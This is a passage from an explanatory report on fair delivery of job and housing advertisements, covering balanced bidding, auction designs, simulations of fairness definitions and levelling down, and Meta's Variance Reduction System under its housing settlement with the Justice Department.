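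If the next two users are both men, the employer can win only one of them, so it can bid low on the first and try to win him at a low price. Suppose the highest rival bid for each man is equally likely to be 2 or 8. An employer that bids 20 on the first man wins him at an average price of 5 and makes an average profit of 15. If it bids 5 instead, it wins the first man only when the price is 2, for a profit of 18. Otherwise it waits for the second man and makes 15 on average. Bidding 5 on the first man therefore gives an expected profit of 16.5.

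If the next three users are a woman and then two men, and the men's views cost 5 each, the employer should bid above its value of 20 for the woman's view. If it bids 20, it loses to the rival's 21 and can then win only one man's view, for a profit of 15. If it outbids the rival, it pays 21 and loses 1 on her view, but it can then win both men's views, for a total profit of 29. Because winning her view lets the employer win a second man's view at a profit of 15, it should be ready to pay up to 35 for hers.

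In both cases, the best bid is the value of the view plus a correction for the future:

best bid = value now + (future profit after winning − future profit after losing)

This gives 20 + (0 − 15) = 5 for the first man and 20 + (30 − 15) = 35 for the woman.

A real employer does not know which user will come next or how long the campaign will run. Nasr and Tschantz therefore treat the campaign as a Markov decision process, a standard tool for planning a series of choices under uncertainty. Under K-parity, the employer needs to know only how far out of balance its audience is and whether the current user is a man or a woman. With K at 10, there are 21 possible imbalances and two sexes, so there are 42 situations. The algorithm starts with a guess at the future profit from each situation and revises the guesses until they stop changing. The employer then looks up what to bid in each auction,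 and skips any auction that would take it over the limit.

The calculation for K-parity took under two minutes on a 2013 laptop, and the one for the ratio took under ten because it has to track both totals, not just their difference. Each bid then took two microseconds. The method assumes that rivals' bids follow a stable pattern, that the employer has no budget limit, and that each auction has the same small chance of being the last. Nasr and Tschantz checked the first assumption on one Yahoo keyword and found that the bids from two successive two-day periods looked very similar. They could not prove that the revisions always converge, but the revisions did converge in their tests.

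### What balanced bidding costs, and who pays

The three-auction example extends to a whole campaign with 100 women and 100 men, the same values and prices as before, and a K large enough that the order of arrival doesn't matter.

| | Employer bids its value | Employer keeps its audience balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Women reached | 0 | 100 |
| Men reached | 100 | 100 |
| Employer's profit | $15 | $14 |
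| Rival's profit | $1 | $0 |
| Platform revenue | $25 | $26 |

The employer loses 1 cent on each woman, the rival no longer earns 1 cent on her, and the platform collects an extra cent because the advertising slot now sells for 21 cents instead of 20. Men see as many job advertisements as before.

The outcome is good here because showing a woman the advertisement costs only slightly more than it is worth to the employer. If the price of reaching a woman rose above 35 cents, the employer would lose money on each pair of one woman and one man. Its best choice would be to reach K men and stop, so hardly anyone would see the advertisement.

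Nasr and Tschantz tested their method in simulated auctions with ten bidders, using the same Yahoo data as Celis and colleagues. The data do not record sex, so the bids for men and women came from the same pool. In these simulations, an employer following the four-fifths ratio with an allowance of 5 kept more than 86 per cent of its usual profit at every mix of men and women they plotted. K-parity cost far more when K was small and one sex was scarce. With K at 100 it cost almost nothing, which is unsurprising because an average bidder would win only about 100 of the roughly 1,000 auctions in a campaign.

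A second set of made-up bids added competitive spillover, with rivals valuing women about three times as much as men and the employer's value in between. The employer following the four-fifths ratio kept less than 90 per cent of its profit at best, and much less when the mix of men and women was unfavourable. When women were scarce, rivals won most of them, and the employer then had to stop bidding for men to keep to the ratio. A threefold difference is far larger than the gap in Facebook's suggested bids, so most employers would probably lose less profit than this by balancing their audience.

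With one balanced bidder in each auction, the platform's revenue usually did not fall. The largest fall, 0.7 per cent, came with the strictest version of the ratio rule on the Yahoo data. When more of the ten bidders followed the four-fifths ratio, revenue rose, by up to roughly 20 per cent in the plotted results. Balanced bidders often bid above their value, and in a second-price auction a higher bid can raise the price even when it loses.

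This is consistent with the finding that balance always costs the platform something. Nasr and Tschantz compare their results with a plain second-price auction, which earns less than the maximum, and the employer also pays for the balance. If a platform imposed the method on unwilling employers, some might leave, which the simulations don't capture because they fix the number of bidders at ten.

### Who could use balanced bidding

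Nasr and Tschantz suggest that a platform could offer the method as an option in its advertising tools, or that employers and the firms that bid for them could run it themselves. Either way, the bidder must know each user's sex during the auction, which raises privacy problems. On the wider web, the method works only where exchanges pass on enough information to infer the user's sex.

In the United States, Google and Meta now ban targeting by sex, so an employer cannot use the method on its own. The bans prevent it from paying more to reach women as well as from avoiding them. An equal treatment rule would also rule out the method, because it requires unequal bids for women and men. The platform can still adjust bids on the employer's behalf, as Meta's system does by changing a multiplier on the bid.

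Balanced bidding may also be illegal in the United States. The four-fifths rule was written for hiring practices that look neutral but affect groups differently, whereas a balanced bidder explicitly uses sex to meet a numerical target. Nasr and Tschantz leave open when their method would be legal, and point out that some federal regulations expressly forbid quotas.

### Splitting one campaign into several

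An advertiser without special software can run a separate campaign for each group and adjust the budgets. Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020) tried this on Facebook for Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina, in *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*. Both cities were holding participatory budgeting votes, in which residents choose which local projects to fund, and wanted the voters to resemble the population. Facebook's limits on job, housing and credit advertisements did not apply because the campaigns advertised a vote.

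The team ran identical advertisements to different audiences and asked people who voted to fill in a survey on their race, age and education. At least 75 per cent did. The survey covers people who took part, not everyone who saw the advertisement, so the results also reflect any difference in how willing people were to click and vote.

| Campaign | Intended group | Group's share of the population | Group's share of those who voted and answered |
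|---|---|---|---|
| Durham, Facebook's interest and "affinity" categories | African Americans | 37% | 21% |
| Durham, lookalike audience | African Americans | 37% | 21% |
| Durham, list from voter records | African Americans | 37% | 69% |
| Greensboro, list from voter records | African Americans | 41% | 70% |
| Durham, Facebook's categories | Hispanic residents | 14% | 12% |

African Americans were under-represented among the voters recruited through Facebook's own categories for reaching them. No division of the budget among these campaigns could fix this, because if every campaign brings in less than 37 per cent African Americans, so does any mixture of them. Some narrow campaigns also recruited fewer people from the intended group per dollar than a broader one. The voter lists solved the problem, since a city that got a third of its votes from the list campaign and two-thirds from the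 interest campaign would have reached exactly 37 per cent.

With enough lists, an advertiser could run a separate campaign for every combination of race, age and sex, but small audiences cost more per vote and reveal more about the people in them. Gelauff and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that groups the lists into a few larger campaigns and divides the budget among them. In simulations on their data, it came close to matching the population on most combinations at a modest cost per vote. The algorithm relies on the platform spending each campaign's money across groups in fixed proportions, which advertisers cannot check.

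Facebook rejected Lambrecht and Tucker's separate campaigns for women and men, and an employer that copied the method would run into the same obstacle. Uploading a list of people chosen by race for a job advertisement would probably also break Meta's ban on discriminatory targeting.

### Auctions that treat similar users alike

All these methods require knowing which group each user belongs to. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019) describes auctions that do not. They are based on individual fairness, the principle that two people who are similar for the purpose at hand should have similar chances of seeing an advertisement. If two people are 0.1 apart on a scale of difference from 0 to 1, their chances of seeing any set of job advertisements may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

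The rule covers sets of advertisements because small differences can add up. If a man is 5 percentage points more likely than an equally qualified woman to see each of ten advertisements for well-paid jobs, his chance of seeing one of the ten can be 50 points higher.

A standard auction easily breaks this rule, because raising a bid by one cent can change an advertiser's chance of winning from 0% to 100%. Chawla and colleagues replace it with a lottery in which each advertiser's chance of winning is proportional to its bid raised to a power, l. When l is 1, this is the same lottery as in the contest model. As l grows, the highest bidder wins more often.

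The lottery gives similar people similar chances only if the advertisers bid similar amounts for them. For two people a distance d apart, an advertiser's bids may differ by a factor of at most

((1 + d)/(1 − d))^(1/l)

A neutral auditor could check the bids, and the platform would never need to know who is similar to whom. The price is a lower total of winning bids, which Chawla and colleagues use as a rough measure of value to the platform and its advertisers. With k advertisers, where k is at least 9, the lottery keeps at least this fraction of the highest possible total:

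1/k + ((k − 1)/k) × (k − 1)^(−1/l)

With ten advertisers and l at 4, the platform is guaranteed at least 62 per cent of the value, and bids for two people 0.1 apart may differ by 5 per cent. With l at 10, the guarantee rises to 82 per cent, but the bids may differ by only 2 per cent. The platform is therefore guaranteed most of the value only if regulators hold advertisers to nearly equal bids for similar people, which is a strict form of equal treatment.

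These conditions apply within a category, such as jobs, and do not stop a retailer from outbidding every employer to reach women. For competition between categories, Chawla and colleagues let each user name the categories they care about and guarantee that no other user sees more advertisements from those categories. They argue against showing everyone the same number of credit advertisements, because someone looking for a nursery would then see fewer nursery advertisements to match the credit advertisements shown to someone who isn't. Their approach respects what people want, but a woman who has never considered engineering is unlikely to select it, and equal exposure rules are partly meant to reach women like her.

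### Setting targets for clicks

Fixed limits on exposure are not the only way to define balance. Li, Rong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Advertisement Allocation Under Customer Choices and Algorithmic Fairness*, studied an online shop that shows each customer several advertisements at once. The shop maximises

value of the clicks + λ × fairness score

where λ is a weight that it chooses. At zero it cares only about money, and as λ grows it gives up more value for balance. The fairness score can be any of several common measures, such as how well the worst-off group does, as long as it is concave.

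Before the campaign, the platform calculates a target number of clicks for each advertisement from each type of customer. During the campaign, it tracks the "debt", the clicks it should have delivered by now minus those it has. If an advertisement's target is 5 clicks from women per 1,000 customers and it has received 7 such clicks after 2,000 customers, the debt is 3. The platform shows each new customer the set of advertisements likely to reduce the debt most. If budgets grow in proportion to campaign length, the results approach the best possible as campaigns get longer, and the gap per customer at least halves each time the length quadruples.

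In simulations, the method spent budgets more evenly over time than the standard alternatives did. It also ran much faster. With four slots to fill, it calculated the targets in about a hundredth of a second, compared with a minute for the usual approach. Li and colleagues report that adding the fairness score made the allocation much fairer and reduced value only slightly. But their model takes bids as given, so it does not account for how advertisers might respond to the rule.

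Equalizing clicks can also make exposure unequal. Women clicked on Lambrecht and Tucker's careers advertisement at a higher rate than men, so a platform seeking equal clicks from equally sized groups of men and women would show it to women about a fifth less often.

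## A simulation of what equal delivery costs and who pays

The auction and bidding designs are each meant to satisfy a given definition of balance at low cost. Baumann and colleagues compared several definitions in one simulation, measuring what each cost the platform and how many women and men saw the advertisement.

### The platform's choice

The simulation leaves out the auction. A platform such as Meta runs the auctions and also bids for advertisers, so Baumann and colleagues treat delivery as a yes-or-no choice for each slot. The platform earns α if it shows the opportunity advertisement and the user clicks. If it uses the slot for something else, such as a retailer's advertisement, it earns β. For a user who clicks with probability p, showing the opportunity advertisement is worth α × p on average, so the platform shows it when

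p > β/α

If a click brings in 20 cents and the slot is worth 3 cents elsewhere, the cut-off is 15 per cent.

Each run creates 1,000 men and 1,000 women with random click probabilities, and Baumann and colleagues repeated every run 30 times. The probabilities follow a power law, in which most people hardly ever click and a few nearly always do. In the basic setting, the average probability is 4.8 per cent, and about 90 people in every 1,000 pass the 15 per cent cut-off.

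Those 90 then click 45 per cent of the time. Real users click far less often. The careers advertisement that Lambrecht and Tucker ran had a click rate below 0.2 per cent. The simulation is therefore more useful for comparing the costs of the rules than for estimating how much any of them would cost Meta.

### Three definitions of fair delivery

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women would click on a job advertisement if they saw it. The platform shows it to 100 men, of whom 30 click, and to 50 women, of whom 15 click.

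| Definition | What must be equal | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (equal exposure) | Share of the group that sees the advertisement | 10% | 5% |
| Equality of opportunity | Share that sees it among those who would click | 75% | 75% |
| Predictive parity | Share that clicks among those who see it | 30% | 30% |

This delivery meets the second and third definitions and fails the first. A simple identity connects the three:

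share that sees it = share that would click × share of would-be clickers reached ÷ click rate

For men this is 4% × 75% ÷ 30%, or 10 per cent, and for women it is 2% × 75% ÷ 30%, or 5 per cent. If men and women are not equally likely to click, the three definitions cannot all hold at once, so somebody has to choose between them.

Equality of opportunity is the hardest to check in practice, because the number of people who missed an advertisement but would have clicked on it is known only in a simulation.

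Under predictive parity, if the common click rate has to be lower than a group's average, the platform does best by withholding the advertisement from the people in that group who are most likely to click. This does not happen in the main scenarios, where the people who see the advertisement click far more often than average.

### What each definition costs

Baumann and colleagues ran four scenarios. Men always have an average click rate of 4.8 per cent, and their slots are always worth 3 cents to other advertisers. (The paper gives no currency, but cents make the amounts easier to read.)

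| What differs for women | Range tried | Cost to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A click is worth 3 cents to $1 | None |
| Value of their slots to others (competitive spillover) | 3 cents to $1 | The same under every definition |
| Average click rate | 4.8% down to 0.5% | Up to 4% under statistical parity, about 0.01% under predictive parity |
| Both | Click rate 1%, slots 3 cents to $1 | Highest under statistical parity; rises with spillover, then falls |

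When men's and women's slots differ only in value, both groups have the same distribution of click probabilities. A single cut-off for everybody then satisfies every definition of fairness, so all the definitions cost the same.

The definitions give different results when click rates differ. Solving the model for the widest gap, with a click worth $1, shows why. The figures are for 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

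| | Men, no rule | Women, no rule | Men, statistical parity | Women, statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement | 161 | 17 | 131 | 131 |
| Click | 46 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Click rate among viewers | 29% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| Would-be clickers reached | 97% | 97% | 95% | 100% |

With no rule, click rates are almost equal for men and women, and so are the shares of would-be clickers reached. Enforcing predictive parity or equality of opportunity therefore changes very little and costs almost nothing. A regulator who chose either rule for its low cost would still leave about 161 men and 17 women seeing the advertisement.

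Statistical parity adds 114 women to the audience, who together produce about 0.15 of a click. The platform earns only from clicks, so it gives up 114 slots for almost no money. The employer gets 84 more views in total and pays for about one fewer click.

Baumann and colleagues point out that a 4 per cent loss could be substantial in an industry that earns nearly $100 billion a year. But the loss applies only to slots for which an opportunity advertisement competes, and its size depends on how much the groups' click rates differ. In a second set of runs, they raised men's average click rate to about 28 per cent, and the loss grew. Solving that version with women's average click rate at 1 per cent gives a revenue loss of about 6 per cent under statistical parity.

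The case for the cheaper definitions also depends on the platform making accurate predictions. The simulated platform knows every user's true click probability, but real predictions can be wrong, as Ali and colleagues found when Facebook steered near-invisible pictures towards men or women. If a platform underestimates how many women would click on an engineering job, a check of equality of opportunity that uses the same predictions will not detect the error.

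*Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026) extended the simulation by adding the chance that a user understands the advertisement and a penalty for withholding it. The platform kept 98 to 100 per cent of its utility under every rule tested, but equality of opportunity was the most expensive rule rather than one of the cheapest. The two groups had the same spread of click probabilities, so the rules should have cost about the same. The difference may come from forcing exact equality within each random sample, and it is too small to show which rule is cheaper in general.

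### Levelling down

Competitive spillover causes a worse problem than lost revenue. The table shows results for the spillover scenario at several values of a woman's slot, with a click worth 20 cents and a man's slot worth 3 cents. Audience figures are per 1,000 people of each sex.

| Value of a woman's slot elsewhere | Men / women reached, no rule | Each sex reached, equal exposure | Platform's loss |
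|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 90 / 90 | 90 | 0% |
| 10 cents | 90 / 34 | 55 | 0.7% |
| 20 cents | 90 / 0 | 27 | 1.4% |
| 30 cents | 90 / 0 | 10 | 1.5% |
| 40 cents | 90 / 0 | 0 | 1.3% |
| $1 | 90 / 0 | 0 | 0.5% |

To keep the shares equal, the platform has to add or remove one man and one woman together. Showing the advertisement to such a pair earns at most 40 cents, even if both are certain to click, and costs 3 cents plus whatever the woman's slot is worth elsewhere. If her slot is worth more than 37 cents, every pair loses money. The platform's cheapest way to keep the shares equal is then to stop showing the advertisement to men, while women, who were not seeing it before, still do not see it. Baumann and colleagues report that this happens at about 35 cents in their simulated samples.

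This is pure levelling down. The platform loses less at $1 than at 20 cents, so a regulator who looked only at the platform's revenue might conclude that the rule worked best at $1, where it did the most harm.

Before the turning point, the rule adds women to the audience but removes more men. At 20 cents, it adds 27 women and removes 63 men.

The simulation's range of slot values is extreme. If a woman's slot is worth a tenth more than a man's, about the difference in Facebook's suggested bids, the advertisement reaches 90 men and 86 women. Closing that gap costs the platform about 0.004 per cent of its revenue and removes hardly anyone from the audience. Severe levelling down happens only when one advertiser, or one kind of advertiser, wants a group far more than others do. Even so, Imana and colleagues found that Meta's own system reduced reach when they tested it from outside.

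### Holding total views constant

Baumann and colleagues tried a remedy by rerunning every scenario and requiring the platform to show the advertisement as many times as it would have without the rule.

| Value of a woman's slot elsewhere | Each sex reached, total views held constant | Platform's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 62 | 0.7% |
| 20 cents | 45 | 1.7% |
| 40 cents | 45 | 3.0% |
| $1 | 45 | 3.9% |

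Women now always gain. The cost moves to the platform and keeps rising as the spillover grows. Men still lose half their views when the spillover is large.

The remedy costs the platform little when the gap is moderate. In the worked example of the auction by Celis and colleagues, keeping the employer's audience at 75 people instead of letting it fall to about 67 raises the platform's revenue loss from about 1.2 to 1.4 per cent. The eight extra views cost the platform less than 3 cents in total.

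Fixing the total audience can be counterproductive, though, when women click less often than men. At the widest gap in click rates, statistical parity alone raises the total audience from 178 to 262. Holding the total at 178 would limit the audience to 89 women and 89 men and raise the platform's loss from 3.5 to 5.1 per cent. It makes more sense to treat the old total as a minimum than as a fixed number.

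Regulators would also have trouble enforcing it, because once a rule is in force, nobody can observe how many views the advertisement would have had otherwise. A platform could estimate the number by exempting a random sample of users, but delivery to those users would still be skewed. Baumann and colleagues also note that the platform may pass its costs on to advertisers unless regulation prevents it.

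### Taxes, subsidies and advertisers who leave

Advertisers in the simulation do not respond to the rules. The employer pays the same for a click under every rule, and other advertisers value women's slots just as much as before. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies*, by Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier (2022), who all worked at Meta, studies a market in which advertisers do respond. Each has a fixed budget, buys the views that give it the most value for money and keeps whatever it does not spend. Prices adjust until demand matches the supply of views.

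In this market the platform can equalise exposure through prices. It taxes an employer's views in the group that sees more of its advertisement and subsidises views in the other group by the same amount. This resembles the shifts in the auction that Celis and colleagues designed. The platform does not need to know what a view is worth to anyone. It tracks who sees the advertisement and keeps raising the tax and the subsidy slightly for as long as the imbalance lasts. Peysakhovich and colleagues proved that this process settles on the right amounts if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate, and in 50 randomly generated markets it quickly came close to them.

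An employer can also decide that balanced views are not worth buying. In one example, two employers and two retailers have $1 each and compete for views by groups A and B. One employer values all of group B's views at $1.50 and all of group A's at 40 cents. With no rule, each group's views sell for $1.50 in total, and this employer buys a third of group B's.

Under the parity rule, an employer must buy equal amounts from both groups, so its tax and subsidy cancel out. The two retailers, each interested in a different group, spend $1 each, so all the views from both groups cost $2. They are worth only $1.90 to the employer, so it buys nothing. Both employers drop out, nobody sees a job advertisement, and the retailers get every view for $1 per group instead of $1.50. The platform's revenue falls from $3 to $2.

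How often this would happen is unknown. Peysakhovich and colleagues generated 100 random markets, each with eight advertisers and ten kinds of slot, and total exposure to the protected group did not fall in any of them. But they drew every advertiser's values from the same range, so nearly all the advertisers wanted to spend their whole budgets. Employers with low values and rich rivals are the most likely to leave, and the random markets contained few such employers.

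The simulation also included a floor, under which opportunity advertisers as a whole must get at least a set share of the protected group's views. The platform pays for this with a single subsidy for all of them. In the random markets, these advertisers started with less than 15 per cent of the views, and the floor was 30 per cent. The floor mostly moved value from other advertisers to the subsidised ones. A subsidised employer that mainly wants to reach the other group can still lose, because rivals who can no longer afford the protected group's views start bidding for the other group's views.

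### Equality that helps nobody

If a rule takes a job advertisement away from 90 men and gives it to no women, someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the result is better in at least one way. Critics reply that an outcome can't be better in any way if it is better for nobody, and conclude that equality has no value in itself. The philosopher Temkin defends equality in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, but calls this perhaps the most prevalent and powerful argument against it. Derek Parfit named it the levelling-down objection in a 1991 lecture, although Temkin notes elsewhere that opponents of equality had long relied on it.

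Temkin answers that the objection depends on a broader principle, which he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. This principle rules out much more than equality, though it sounds obvious. Suppose a murderer who was never caught dies rich and happy, long after everyone who knew the victim. Many people would think it a pity that he prospered, even though it was bad for nobody. Temkin argues that the Slogan conflicts with desert in this way, and also with freedom, rights, autonomy and virtue, so anyone who cares about these has reason to reject it.

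Marc Ramsay defends the Slogan, arguing that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all be explained by what they do for people, but that equality of outcome cannot. Doran (2001), in *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, gives up the Slogan but keeps the levelling-down objection. He distinguishes ideals that attach value to individuals in a particular way from those that do not, and argues that one can reject equality on that ground without rejecting the other ideals.

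Even if Temkin is right, egalitarians need not support levelling down, because an outcome can be better in one respect and worse overall. Most egalitarians also care whether people hear about jobs.

The objection is also weaker for job advertisements than for most loan advertisements. Job applicants compete with one another, so when fewer men see a vacancy, a woman who hears of it from a friend has a better chance of getting it. One borrower's loan application does not usually reduce another's chance of approval.

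Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that reaching fairness only by levelling down wastes the chance to achieve substantive equality. They propose "levelling up", in which a system must meet a minimum standard for every group. For advertising, that would mean a minimum exposure for each group. In the scenario where a woman's slot is worth 40 cents elsewhere, a minimum of 45 women per 1,000 would leave men's 90 views unchanged and cost the platform 2.8 per cent, slightly less than splitting the original number of views equally. The advertisement would still reach twice as many men as women.

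## Meta's Variance Reduction System

In January 2023, Meta began using software called the Variance Reduction System to equalise the delivery of housing advertisements in the United States. It did this under a settlement with the Justice Department that set the first agreed limit on how far the people who see an advertisement may differ from the people the advertiser chose.

### The housing case

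The federal housing department filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018. It charged the company with breaking the Fair Housing Act in March 2019, the same month Facebook settled with the civil rights groups. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, which obliged the Justice Department to sue. The two sides put off the lawsuit while they negotiated. The Justice Department filed it, together with a settlement, on June 21, 2022, nearly six years after ProPublica first bought its test advertisements.

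According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the government alleged that Meta had encouraged advertisers to include or exclude users by protected attributes, and that its lookalike tool and delivery software both relied partly on those attributes. The 2019 settlements had dealt with advertisers' targeting and the lookalike tool but set no limit on the delivery software. The Justice Department described the lawsuit as its first to challenge algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act.

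Meta denied any wrongdoing, and the judge approved the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) without ruling on any question of fact or law. The case therefore left open whether a platform breaks the Act when its software skews who sees an advertisement that a landlord aimed at everybody. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. That is trivial for a company of its size, so the settlement mattered mainly for what Meta promised to do.

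In the settlement, Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and to build a system that would bring the audience of each housing advertisement closer, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity, to the mix of people eligible to see it. The Fair Housing Act also protects religion, disability, national origin and families with children, but the settlement does not require Meta to measure delivery to any of these groups.

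The settlement gave the two sides until December 16, 2022 to agree on how much the skew had to shrink, and it would have become void at the end of the year if they had failed. After a short extension from the court, they told the judge on January 9, 2023 that they had agreed on targets. That agreement also lengthened the settlement's term to four years, ending on June 27, 2026. In return, the government gave up its claims over the conduct in the complaint once the system was running.

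Meta promised more than the settlement required. In June 2022 it said it would also use the new system for employment and credit advertisements, according to Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022). In July 2023, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) repeated the plan, with the change due later that year, and Imana and colleagues report that Meta has since carried it out. The targets and the outside reviewer cover only housing, so Meta has no duty to show how well the system works for jobs and loans.

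### Measuring the skew

The system compares two sets of percentages. The eligible ratio describes the people who could have seen the advertisement, and the delivery ratio describes the people who did. For women, the two are:

eligible ratio = impressions of any advertisement shown to eligible women in the last 30 days ÷ impressions of any advertisement shown to the whole eligible audience in the last 30 days

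delivery ratio = impressions of this advertisement shown to women ÷ all impressions of this advertisement

The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one advertisement on Meta's platforms in those 30 days. The eligible ratio is based on impressions rather than people, so heavy users count for more. If an audience has 1,000 women who each saw 200 advertisements in the month and 1,000 men who each saw 300, the eligible ratio is 40 per cent women and 60 per cent men, although the audience is half female. A housing advertisement with 10,000 impressions matches that ratio if it is shown 4,000 times to women and 6,000 times to men. It fills 2 per cent of each group's ad slots, but the average man sees it six times and the average woman four.

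This is therefore a version of equal exposure that equalises shares of slots rather than shares of people. The two are the same only if each group spends equally long on the platform.

Variance, in Meta's system, measures the distance between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If the eligible ratio is 50 per cent men and 50 per cent women, and the delivery ratio is 40 per cent men and 60 per cent women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would make the two match. (The measure has nothing to do with the variance that statisticians calculate. They know it as the earth mover's distance, or, in this simple form, as half the L1 distance.)

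For race, the sum runs over four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and other. Here a single figure can hide a good deal. Consider an advertisement for flats in a town with few African American users:

| | White | Hispanic | African American | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Delivery ratio | 84.2% | 10.5% | 0% | 5.3% |

The differences add up to 10 percentage points, so the variance is 5 per cent. That meets the stricter of the two thresholds in the settlement, although no African American user saw the advertisement.

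The baseline also takes the advertiser's targeting as given. If a lender uploads a list of past customers who are 80 per cent men, and men and women on the list use the platform equally, the eligible ratio is 80 per cent men and the system will aim for that. The system corrects what happens after the advertiser has chosen an audience, so limits on targeting are still needed to address skew in the audience itself.

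The baseline also does not account for differences in interest. Meta treats this as an open question, noting that American employment law considers qualifications when it compares groups and that credit law accepts some financial differences. Showing a user a job advertisement to balance its audience may also displace another vacancy that the user would have preferred. The government and Meta still settled on the eligible audience as the baseline, and it is hard to see what else they could have used without an agreed way to separate free preferences from those shaped by past exclusion.

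### Estimating race and adding noise

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames with figures on the racial makeup of each postcode area.

For example, suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 per cent are African American, and an African American person is four times as likely as a white person to live in a certain postcode. For someone with that surname in that postcode, the odds of being African American are 0.4 × 4 to 0.6, or 1.6 to 0.6, a probability of 73 per cent. Meta assigns a person to a group when the probability passes 50 per cent. A higher cut-off would reduce mistakes but leave more people without a group.

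Meta uses these estimates only to produce totals, and it adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work back to an individual, a technique called differential privacy. The noise also affects the system's results. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checks Meta's figures, ran made-up data through the calculation with and without noise in its first review, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023). The average variance by race was 5.0 per cent without noise and 6.7 per cent with it. The share of advertisements with a variance of 5 per cent or less fell from 54.2 per cent without noise to 32.9 per cent with it.

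Noise usually raises the measured variance because a delivery ratio already close to the eligible ratio has little room to move closer. Meta's results therefore tend to look worse than they are. The effect on any single advertisement is also unpredictable. In 30 runs on the same data, one advertisement's measured variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 per cent.

### How the controller changes bids

Once the system has measured a skew, it has to change who wins the auctions. It does this through a part called the controller, which adjusts the pacing multiplier that already scales an advertiser's bids to its budget. In the January 2023 paper, *Toward fairness in personalized ads*, Meta describes the process in roughly this order:

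1. Before launch, the controller learns in a simulation of the auctions. It tries random boosts and gets a reward when they reduce variance. This is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.
2. A new advertisement runs without any adjustment until it has collected a fixed number of impressions, k.
3. The system counts those impressions by age, sex and estimated race, adds noise, and compares the totals with the eligible ratio.
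4. For the next k impressions, the controller decides in each auction whether to boost the advertisement, depending on whether this user is likely to reduce the skew.
5. The system measures again, the controller adjusts its strategy, and the cycle repeats until the campaign ends. A final measurement then covers the whole campaign.

A boost raises the bid in the total value formula. In an earlier example, an employer offered $2 a click and the platform predicted that 1 per cent of women would click, so the advertisement was worth 2 cents and lost every auction for a woman to a rival worth 3 cents. Any boost above 1.5 lifts the employer's value past the rival's. Imana and colleagues, who also draw on a 2023 paper by Timmaraju and colleagues at Meta, say the controller lowers bids as well as raising them.

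The system treats a skew the same way whether it comes from rival bids, click predictions or chance, because Meta found these causes too difficult to tell apart. It therefore also acts on competitive spillover, which no change to Meta's own predictions would remove.

The controller receives a numerical summary of the content and advertisements that the user has interacted with, along with the latest totals for the campaign. It does not receive the user's age, sex or race. Meta also removes inputs that use protected attributes, or whose names suggest them, from the software that delivers housing, employment and credit advertisements in the United States and Canada.

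A controller without data on who is a woman can still send more impressions to women, because much of that information can be inferred from behaviour. Meta concedes that the summaries probably correlate with demographic groups, although it stresses that behaviour also reflects the time of day, current events and much else. The system depends on the same kind of correlation that undermined a ban on using sex in Special Ad Audiences.

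The design has some weak points, most of which Meta lists itself. The controller has few chances to correct a small campaign. If k is 15, as in Meta's example, an advertisement with 15,000 impressions gets 1,000 rounds and one with 150 gets ten. A smaller k would allow more rounds but weaken privacy. Fifteen impressions also give only a rough measure of how balanced delivery is. If delivery were perfectly balanced between men and women, chance alone would produce six or fewer impressions for women in about 30 per cent of rounds, before Meta adds noise.

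The goals can also conflict. Showing an advertisement to a particular user may improve the balance by race but worsen it by sex, so the controller has to trade one off against the other. Meta added age as a goal, although the housing settlement does not cover it. During the campaign, the system has to predict who will be online. If a big event brings in an unusual crowd, the eligible ratio changes and some skew remains.

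### Targets and results

The settlement measures Meta's compliance across its housing advertisements as a whole, using coverage, the percentage of advertisements whose variance is at or below 10 or 5 per cent. The Justice Department (2023), in a joint letter with Meta to the court, set targets that rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed level until the end of the agreement. The figures below are for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, which the letter says make up the vast majority.

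| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, January to April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second, slightly lower set of targets covers all housing advertisements with at least 300 impressions. From December 2023, 90.2 per cent of these advertisements must be within 10 per cent by sex and 80.1 per cent by race. In the summer of 2024, Meta reached 93.7 per cent for sex and 83.8 per cent for race. Advertisements with fewer than 300 impressions do not count towards any target.

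Meta met every target in the five periods from January 2023 to August 2024. In 2024, about one in seven larger housing advertisements still had a variance by race above 10 per cent, and the agreement would have allowed one in five. The targets apply only to a proportion of advertisements and do not limit the variance of the rest, so a variance of 11 per cent counts the same as one of 40 per cent.

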